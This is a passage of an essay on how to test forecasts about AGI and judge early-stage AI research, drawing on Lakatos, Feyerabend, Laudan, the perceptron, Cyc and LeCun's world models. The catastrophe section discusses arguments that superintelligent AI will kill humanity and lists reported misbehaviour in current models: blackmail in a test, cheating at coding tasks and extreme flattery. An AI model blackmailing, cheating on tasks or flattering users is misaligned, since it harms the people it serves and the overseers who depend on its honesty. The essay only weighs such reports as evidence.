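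A good record on interim predictions supports a forecast of AGI only if people who doubt the forecast would have predicted something else. In a survey of 421 people about AI in 2025, the doubters mostly predicted similar things. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared respondents who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 with those who expected this later. The first group predicted higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Some people with long timelines expect rapid progress on benchmarks but think it is weak evidence of progress on real work. According to Epoch AI, this is a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away.

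Real-world effects should separate such rivals better than benchmarks do. The forecasters in the survey did well on several benchmarks. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7. But they underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when the total was $30.4 billion. *AI 2027* describes an end of 2026 in which AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast and a leading company is worth $2.5 trillion. A sceptic who expects AI to remain a modest aid to researchers can forecast a smaller speed-up and later check which forecast was closer.

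Even so, the AI Futures Project doubted that anyone could be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. Kokotajlo's view has gone back and forth. His median for the full automation of coding was 2029 in early 2026, and Lee gives his date in April as 2028. According to thezvi, Kokotajlo's baseline became an intelligence explosion in 2027 after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on how much AI is accelerating AI research. A forecaster who was only protecting a failed prediction would have kept moving the date later.

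### Forecasts of catastrophe

Some forecasts have a decisive test that nobody would want to run. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI trained by anything like present methods will end up with preferences very different from ours, and that once it is more powerful than people, it will kill them all as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Building such an AI would test the claim, but it would also kill everyone if the claim is true.

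Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call Yudkowsky and Soares's theory "functionally unfalsifiable". They wrote the essay for Mechanize and have an obvious interest in the question, since their critics say the company's work will destroy the world. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they want the theory to make testable predictions about the weaker systems that come first, and they say it makes none. According to the essay, Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models as capable and as easy to make friendly as today's, and afterwards maintained that their theory had been compatible with such models all along.

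Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence about its goals, because developers trained it to sound friendly. If a model would behave well whether or not it had dangerous goals, its good behaviour is not evidence either way (in Bayes' rule, its likelihood ratio is 1). Barnett and colleagues answer with the example of a co-worker who brings home-made biscuits to the office. The biscuits might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. Both points are correct. Friendly behaviour may not be evidence against the theory that AI will cause disaster, but it cannot be evidence for it either, so a high probability of disaster needs other support.

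Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difficulty of testing their claim largely to the difference between the time before an AI could kill everyone if it tried and the time after. Engineers can test their methods in the first period, but the methods must already work when the second begins. Waiting for the decisive test therefore means accepting the danger described in the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people have to act on an argument, as they would when designing a probe that nobody could repair after launch.

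Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line is so sharp. They point out that many agents fall between powerless and all-powerful, such as Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. They argue that if AI passes through that range gradually, engineers can find and correct faults on the way, as they did with cars and aeroplanes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that dragons that grow up slowly are no safer once they are fully grown. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows anything about how dragons mature.

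The charge of unfalsifiability partly applies to both sides. If both expect friendly chatbots today and differ only about superintelligence, nothing observed today can count against only one of them. Barnett and colleagues' position is somewhat easier to test, though, because they say that models have become much more controllable from one version to the next, and a lasting reversal of that trend would count against them. It is harder to find an observation of present models that Yudkowsky and Soares would accept as evidence against their theory.

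Both sides already treat some evidence as relevant. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour in existing models, including blackmail in a test, cheating at coding tasks and extreme flattery, and say that a theory of alien drives predicts them. Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list is recognisably human. To test the two theories against each other, each side could predict what kinds of misbehaviour will turn up in the next generation of models. People who didn't know which prediction came from which theory could then sort the new cases.

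Another test is whether safety training that works on one model still works on a much more capable successor. Barnett and colleagues should expect that it usually will, or that developers can fix it in time, while Yudkowsky and Soares should expect failures that become more serious as abilities grow. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a more advanced model, fits both accounts, because the company found the model insufficiently aligned but did so before releasing it. A long series of such cases, with records of how severe each problem was and how long it took to fix, would be more informative.

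Studies of what happens inside models might help most, because they don't depend on what a model has learned to say. One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* complained that the scenario's forecasts about revenue and benchmarks get strict grades, while nobody can grade "the model was aligned" until something goes wrong. He hoped that such studies would eventually provide a way to measure alignment. Until they do, people deciding whether to continue a dangerous training run can still weigh the drawbacks of a pause against the chance of an accident, without waiting for either theory to be confirmed.

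Bets can test how sincere forecasters are. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a bet, running to the end of 2027, with a man who thought AGI was zero to five years away and about 90 percent likely to end in doom. Someone who predicts extinction can't collect winnings after it happens, so the bet is worth taking only if the doubter pays first and gets back a larger sum if everyone is still alive at the end. The bet shows what each side believes, but survival to 2028 would be little evidence against the theory of Yudkowsky and Soares unless somebody had built a superintelligent machine by then.

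### Can anyone forecast a discovery?

Popper objected to long-range forecasts in general. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that no scientific method can predict what people will come to know. Anyone who could state a future discovery in full today would already have made it, so nobody can predict the course of history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge.

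In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch distinguishes prediction from prophecy, by which he means claiming to know things that depend on ideas nobody has had yet. He thinks AGI depends on such an idea, an explanation of how minds create new explanations. On this view, "80 percent within four years" has no basis when the forecaster gives it, although the Brier score would still show afterwards how far off it was.

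Forecasters who don't know the solution to a problem can often still predict that people will solve it. The respondents in Epoch AI's survey could not have described the techniques that would raise the FrontierMath score from 2 to 40.7 percent, but their median forecast was off by less than a percentage point. Popper acknowledged that his argument does not rule out every kind of social prediction. Deutsch could reply that the survey's forecast was for a single year, in which developers improved existing methods, and that such a trend won't show when someone will have a new idea.

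The disagreement is about whether AGI needs a new idea. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis thinks researchers still have to solve continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning. Past progress is a reasonable guide to when AGI will arrive if more computing power and steady engineering can solve these problems, but a poor one if any of them requires a discovery comparable to the theory of evolution.

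Sceptics who give dates face the same objection, because predicting that progress will stop also means predicting what people will discover. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* is a confident title, and anyone who holds that view because a crucial idea is missing has to believe that nobody will have the idea by then. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses the psychologist of having found it implausible, at each stage since 2019, that AI would become more intelligent than it already was.

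A forecaster can take the objection seriously and still give a range. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that present methods are enough, and a 60 percent chance of AGI within ten years if they are. She declines to guess the chance if a new idea is needed, so it could be anything from 0 to 1. The overall chance is then at least 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent, and at most 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1, or 80 percent. This range is too wide to be of much use to an investor, but it rules out both a 5 percent chance of AGI within the decade and certainty that it will arrive.

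## How to judge early-stage work

If AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet, the people who find it will probably work on it for years before they have much to show. New approaches usually do worse on existing tests than approaches that thousands of engineers have already refined. Suppose an established method scores 80 on some test and gains 2 points a year, while a new one scores 30 and gains 12. The new method would catch up after five years, but a funder who always backs the higher score would drop it long before then. Suppose a second new method also starts at 30 and gains 12 points a year, but never gets past 54. For the first two years, nobody could tell the two new methods apart. A funder who tested strictly would drop both, while one with unlimited patience would keep funding the second even after it stalled.

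The claim "this research will lead to AGI" is not refutable until someone adds a method and a deadline, so a rule that claims must be refutable before anyone considers them gives little guidance on early-stage work. Philosophers of science have debated since the 1960s what to expect of research before its claims can be tested.

### Lakatos on progress and degeneration

The philosopher Imre Lakatos noticed that good scientists often keep theories that observation seems to have refuted. Copernicus's astronomy implied that the nearest stars would appear to shift as the Earth moves round the Sun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* says that nobody detected this shift for nearly three centuries, until instruments became good enough in 1838. By then astronomers had long accepted that the Earth moves.

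Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. The theories in a programme share a hard core of central ideas, which its members decide not to give up. A protective belt of auxiliary assumptions surrounds the core, and members change the belt when a prediction fails. A programme is progressive if its new versions predict facts that no one would expect from rival programmes or common knowledge, and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if it predicts nothing new or its new predictions keep failing. Newton's programme made progress when Edmond Halley used it to predict the return of a comet. Lakatos thought Marxism had degenerated, partly because it had predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised society. It came in Russia instead, and Marxists explained the failed prediction afterwards.

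Altman's claim that OpenAI knows how to build AGI has no officially stated core assumption, but a plausible one is that larger models with more training will become generally intelligent. Lakatos would ask whether supporters of this idea predicted successes that their critics did not expect. Rising benchmark scores would favour the idea over the view of a sceptic who expected a plateau, but not over the view of the doubters in Epoch AI's survey, who mostly expected the same scores. A research programme that passes this test is progressive in Lakatos's sense, but it might still never reach AGI.

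### Feyerabend's objection

Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend thought this account forbade nothing. A programme that seems to be degenerating may recover, so judging it to be degenerating has practical force only with a time limit. But Feyerabend asked in *Consolations for the Specialist*, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

Lakatos answered that he was appraising programmes, not advising scientists or funders. People could stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted that its predictions had failed or that it had made no new ones. Feyerabend compared this to a state whose police may call people criminals but can never arrest them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the problem as still open.

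It also describes an embarrassing case from 1974, when Peter Urbach, working with Lakatos, judged that environmental explanations of differences in IQ scores between groups were degenerating compared with hereditary ones. Thirteen years later, James Flynn showed that scores had risen enormously between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain.

Feyerabend's argument implies that Lakatos could call OpenAI's programme degenerating after a run of bad years without giving anyone a reason to stop working on it. The argument is convincing against a time limit for all of science, but less so against a limit in a particular grant, because a funder can stop paying without refuting the idea, and somebody else can still take it up.

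### Laudan on acceptance and pursuit

The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means spending time developing it. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) explains that people can reasonably pursue an idea without believing it, and that pursuit usually requires less evidence than acceptance, since there may not be any yet. *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement* (Lichtenstein, 2021) warns that talk of "theory choice" hides differences like this one. Two scientists who work on rival theories may agree completely about the evidence.

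Laudan suggested pursuing whichever research tradition has the highest rate of progress in solving problems. This rule would pick the newcomer that gains 12 points a year, but it would also pick the one that gets stuck, and it can't judge an idea too new to have a rate. Von Eckardt (1990) criticised the rule in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, with particular attention to a dispute over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing.

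Duerr and Fischer instead compare expected gains with costs, an idea they take from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. They don't think scientists can usually put numbers on this, but a crude version shows how it works:

**pursue the idea if p × V > C**

Here p is the chance of success, V is what success would be worth, and C is the cost. If success would be worth 100 times the cost, a 2 percent chance is enough, so someone can sensibly fund a project that will almost certainly fail. Some projects are valuable either way. Physicists, for example, expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out.

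People can imagine AGI being so valuable that almost any chance of success would justify almost any cost. One remedy is to compare the project with others that also promise AGI. The value of success is the same for all of them, so the choice depends on their costs and their chances of success. Laudan's distinction between pursuing an idea and accepting it would let OpenAI pursue its approach on fairly weak evidence. Altman went further when he said "we know how", because he was asking people to accept that the approach will work.

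### The perceptron, 1958 to 2012

In July 1958 the United States Navy presented the perceptron, a learning machine designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the demonstration, a computer simulation learned after 50 trials to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. Rosenblatt later complained about exaggeration in the press, though he had made some bold claims himself.

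A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight and compares the total with a threshold t. With two inputs, each 0 or 1, the rule is:

**answer 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t, otherwise answer 0**

After each mistake, the machine adjusts its weights towards the right answer. Researchers soon proved that this procedure finds suitable weights whenever any exist. But none exist for some easy tasks, such as answering 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is on. The machine must answer 1 for either input alone, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t. It must answer 0 when both are off, so t can't be negative. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, and the machine wrongly answers 1 when both are on.

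Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more general limits in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). For example, if each unit receives input from only a small part of a picture, the machine can't determine whether a figure is in one piece. Researchers already knew that extra layers of units could solve the two-input problem, but they had no efficient way to train them. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would be sterile, but they called this an intuitive judgement and said it needed investigation.

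Interest and money moved largely to other kinds of AI, although small groups kept working on neural networks. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error. In 2012 a network trained this way won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 percent, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up.

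Machines now translate speech, as the 1958 publicity for the perceptron promised. The promise was still unjustified, because a test with marked cards was no evidence for it and the machines that eventually succeeded had many layers. Minsky and Papert's proofs about perceptrons were correct, and only their guess about networks with more layers was wrong.

### Cyc, a programme that kept growing

Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to give a computer common sense. His plan was to have people write down, in logical form, the everyday facts that books leave out because readers already know them. He expected that after about ten years of this, the system would know enough to learn most of the rest by reading. He had good reason to try. In the early 1980s, programs that imitated experts worked well on narrow problems but failed absurdly outside them, and a lack of common sense was a reasonable explanation.

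In 1994 the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited with a list of everyday questions, and Cyc could not answer most of them. Lenat kept working on it until his death in 2023. By then Cyc held tens of millions of statements and had some paying customers, but it had never begun to learn on its own as he had planned.

Lenat deserves credit for setting a date and describing what should happen by then. But the number of statements in Cyc kept rising whether or not Cyc was getting closer to learning by reading. Lakatos saw something similar in philosophy. He thought Rudolf Carnap's work on how evidence supports theories looked productive because Carnap kept solving problems, but increasingly these were problems the work itself had created.

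| Case | What people claimed | What the evidence then supported | Case for more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, 1958 | It would walk, talk and be conscious | A simple network can learn a simple distinction | Good, at modest cost |
| Perceptron, 1969 | Further layers would probably not help | One layer can't do some basic tasks | Uncertain |
| Networks with more layers, 1986 | They can learn useful features by themselves | They can on small problems | Good |
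| Cyc, 1984 | With enough facts, it would learn the rest by reading | Programs without common sense fail outside their speciality | Good |
| Cyc, mid-1990s | It would soon start learning by reading | Hand-written facts help with some tasks | Weak without a sign of such learning |

A ten-year limit on all funding would have ended work on neural networks in 1968 and on Cyc in 1994. Ending the neural network work would have been a serious mistake, while ending Cyc would have saved money, but nothing in the table would have let anyone confidently tell the two cases apart in advance. The amounts at stake did differ, since neural network research survived its worst years on little money and Cyc took well over a thousand person-years of work.

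Experts once dismissed neural networks, as people who defend a struggling programme often point out, but they also dismissed many ideas that never recovered and that hardly anyone remembers. If one in 20 stalled programmes eventually succeeds, a programme has a 5 percent chance when all we know is that it has stalled, however famous the one success is.

### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop an alternative to LLMs. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that it "starts with fundamental research" and can't release a product in three months as other start-ups do (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*).

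The company builds on the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which LeCun introduced in 2022. A JEPA system turns what it observes into a compact summary and predicts the summary of what comes next, whereas an LLM predicts the next piece of text. Working with summaries lets the system ignore details that nobody could predict. LeCun expects this to produce a better model of the physical world, which would let the system plan.

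He also makes a limit claim. The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying that LLMs are useful for code but are "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he still called them a dead end in July. An LLM with human-level intelligence would refute him, and two of his predictions are easier to check:

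- **The object on the table.** In 2022 LeCun said that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by the following year.
- **The end of present LLMs.** In January 2025 he said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use them as the central component of an AI system. This can be checked in early 2030.

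The failed prediction doesn't refute his core idea, because he can drop the assumption that text leaves out this sort of physics and still hold that text is not enough. Lakatos would then ask which tasks the revised view predicts LLMs can't do.

LeCun's own programme has produced more precise results. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a May preprint by David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero about a version called LeJEPA. They proved that under certain conditions the system recovers the true variables behind its observations, such as an object's position and speed, up to a rotation:

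**learned summary = rotation × true state**

The guarantee requires that the true variables follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and that the data cover the possible states roughly evenly. Within the class of worlds they studied, it holds for no other distribution. They tested this on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the training data covered the joint angles evenly, the system recovered them with an R² of about 0.95 (1 is perfect). When the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, R² never exceeded 0.5.

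This is progress in Lakatos's sense, because the theory predicted both where the method would work and where it would struggle. It also exposes a difficulty for AMI, since robots doing useful jobs pursue goals and rarely explore evenly. In a second preprint, also from May, LeCun's group found that current world models are brittle.

Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* that in October, LeCun and Balestriero claimed a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times larger. If the result holds up, it counts against the view that size alone determines how well a model understands the world. It counts much less against developers who expect a small specialised model to do better in its speciality and a large one to be more general.

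LeCun's group has therefore said what would count as failure for its theorem and its experiments, but not for the programme as a whole. The News International notes that LeCun gave no definite date for AMI's first world model. AMI could set a test for the programme by naming a physical task that its system should master by a certain year and that LLM-based robots should still fail. Until then, the evidence is good enough to justify pursuing world models, but accepting LeCun's claim that LLMs will never get there would require much more.

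### An essay with a protected core

In 2026 an independent researcher, Longmire, used Lakatos's terms in an essay for LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. Longmire had disclosed using AI for drafting, and the site automatically rejected the essay under its policy on AI-written text. The rejection has no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

Longmire distinguishes derivation, which transforms inputs according to learned patterns, from origination, which reaches new ideas through causal contact with reality. His central claim, or "hard core", is that general intelligence requires origination and that current AI systems can only derive, however large they become. He treats this claim as "irrefutable by methodological decision", the way Newton's followers treated Newton's laws, and asks readers to judge it by its predictions.

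Lakatos does allow researchers to protect a core while they work on it. But the protection is a decision about how to work, so it gives outsiders no reason to believe the core. Support has to come from the predictions, and Longmire says all five have come true:

1. Companies' AI projects will keep failing at a high rate however large the models become.
2. Models will stop short of real generalisation on deliberately unfamiliar tasks.
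3. Training on human approval will not give models accurate confidence in their answers.
4. People will keep making the definition of AGI easier to meet.
5. Models will produce elaborate work with little originality.

Longmire doesn't say when he made his predictions, so readers can't tell which came before the evidence. Lakatos eventually agreed that a known fact can support a programme if nobody designed its core to explain that fact, but Longmire doesn't show that his programme meets this condition. Some of the predictions also don't distinguish his view from others. Someone who blames bad management would expect company projects to fail too, and the prediction about definitions is about people, not machines.

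To support the second prediction, he cites scores of about 1 percent on ARC-AGI-2 from that test's launch in early 2025. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 have since cast doubt on whether the prediction has been confirmed, although those games are more orderly than most real situations.

Longmire does say what would change his mind, which is more than many people do in this debate. He names three results and gives each a probability:

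| Result | His probability | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A "derivation-only" system passes tests of novelty, revises its model from new observations, and gives more varied answers as tasks get stranger | 10% within five years | He could say that any system that passed was not derivation-only |
| Company failure rates fall below about 30% through larger models alone | 5% | Companies usually change how they use AI when models improve |
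| Studies find truly diverse output from LLMs at scale | 15% | He sets no threshold for diversity |

Any one of these would make him revise his view only "moderately". He could close the main loophole by naming the systems in advance, for example all LLMs trained mostly on text, whatever they later do.

The essay also accuses AGI optimists of running a degenerating programme, saying they have relaxed the definition of AGI after each disappointment. One of its examples is OpenAI's definition in terms of economically valuable work, which it dates to 2024. OpenAI published that definition in its 2018 charter, so it can't have been a response to disappointments in 2024. The essay also treats Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Chen and colleagues and a venture-capital firm as one programme, but when one group relaxes the definition, the others haven't retreated.

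### Fair demands on early work

People can reasonably ask researchers to claim no more than their results support, since a good programme would lose only public attention by doing so. In 1958, researchers following this rule would have said that a machine had learned to sort marked cards and that nobody knew how far the method would go.

Early work can also include predictions at its own scale. The robot arm test provided no evidence about human-level intelligence, but its prediction could have turned out false, and the test took few resources.

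Researchers can answer Feyerabend's question about waiting a little longer by stating the conditions under which they would give up. Suppose a programme has a 10 percent chance of being sound, and success would be worth 50 times the cost of each stage. Suppose also that a sound programme would reach each milestone with probability 0.6 and an unsound one with probability 0.1. Each missed milestone then multiplies the odds that the programme is sound by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44.

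| Milestones missed in a row | Chance that the programme is sound | Expected gain per unit spent on the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5.0 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.0% | 0.5 |

The funder should continue after one or two misses and stop after three. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that each miss is independent evidence, but it still shows how to base a limit on costs and evidence instead of an arbitrary number of years. Someone who can continue for a tenth of the cost should wait longer, much as a few researchers did with neural networks.

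Public claims about early-stage work should meet a stricter standard than funding requests. A funder can question the researchers, consult their rivals and spread money over many projects, knowing that most will fail. Newspaper readers can't do these things and will usually take "this machine will be conscious" as something to believe. LeBrun predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise money. If he was even partly right, the label alone is not evidence that a company's work is promising.

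Researchers may object that they can't know their milestones in advance. Duerr and Fischer similarly say that people often pursue an idea hoping for tests whose details only further work will reveal. When LeCun proposed JEPA in 2022, nobody could have asked him to test the Gaussian condition, because his group had not yet discovered it.

Researchers doing early-stage work usually know what they will try next and what results would disappoint them. They can commit to these publicly and revise later milestones as they go, as long as they publish each revision, and the reasons for it, before the results come in. Their commitments should become more precise as the work does. For example, LeCun's group can now say what data should make LeJEPA fail, which it could not have done in 2022.

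This reply doesn't cover every case. Copernicus's followers knew exactly what to look for, but setting milestones would not have given them a telescope good enough to see it. Researchers in that position can fairly ask for patience, as long as they say that the decisive observation is still out of reach.
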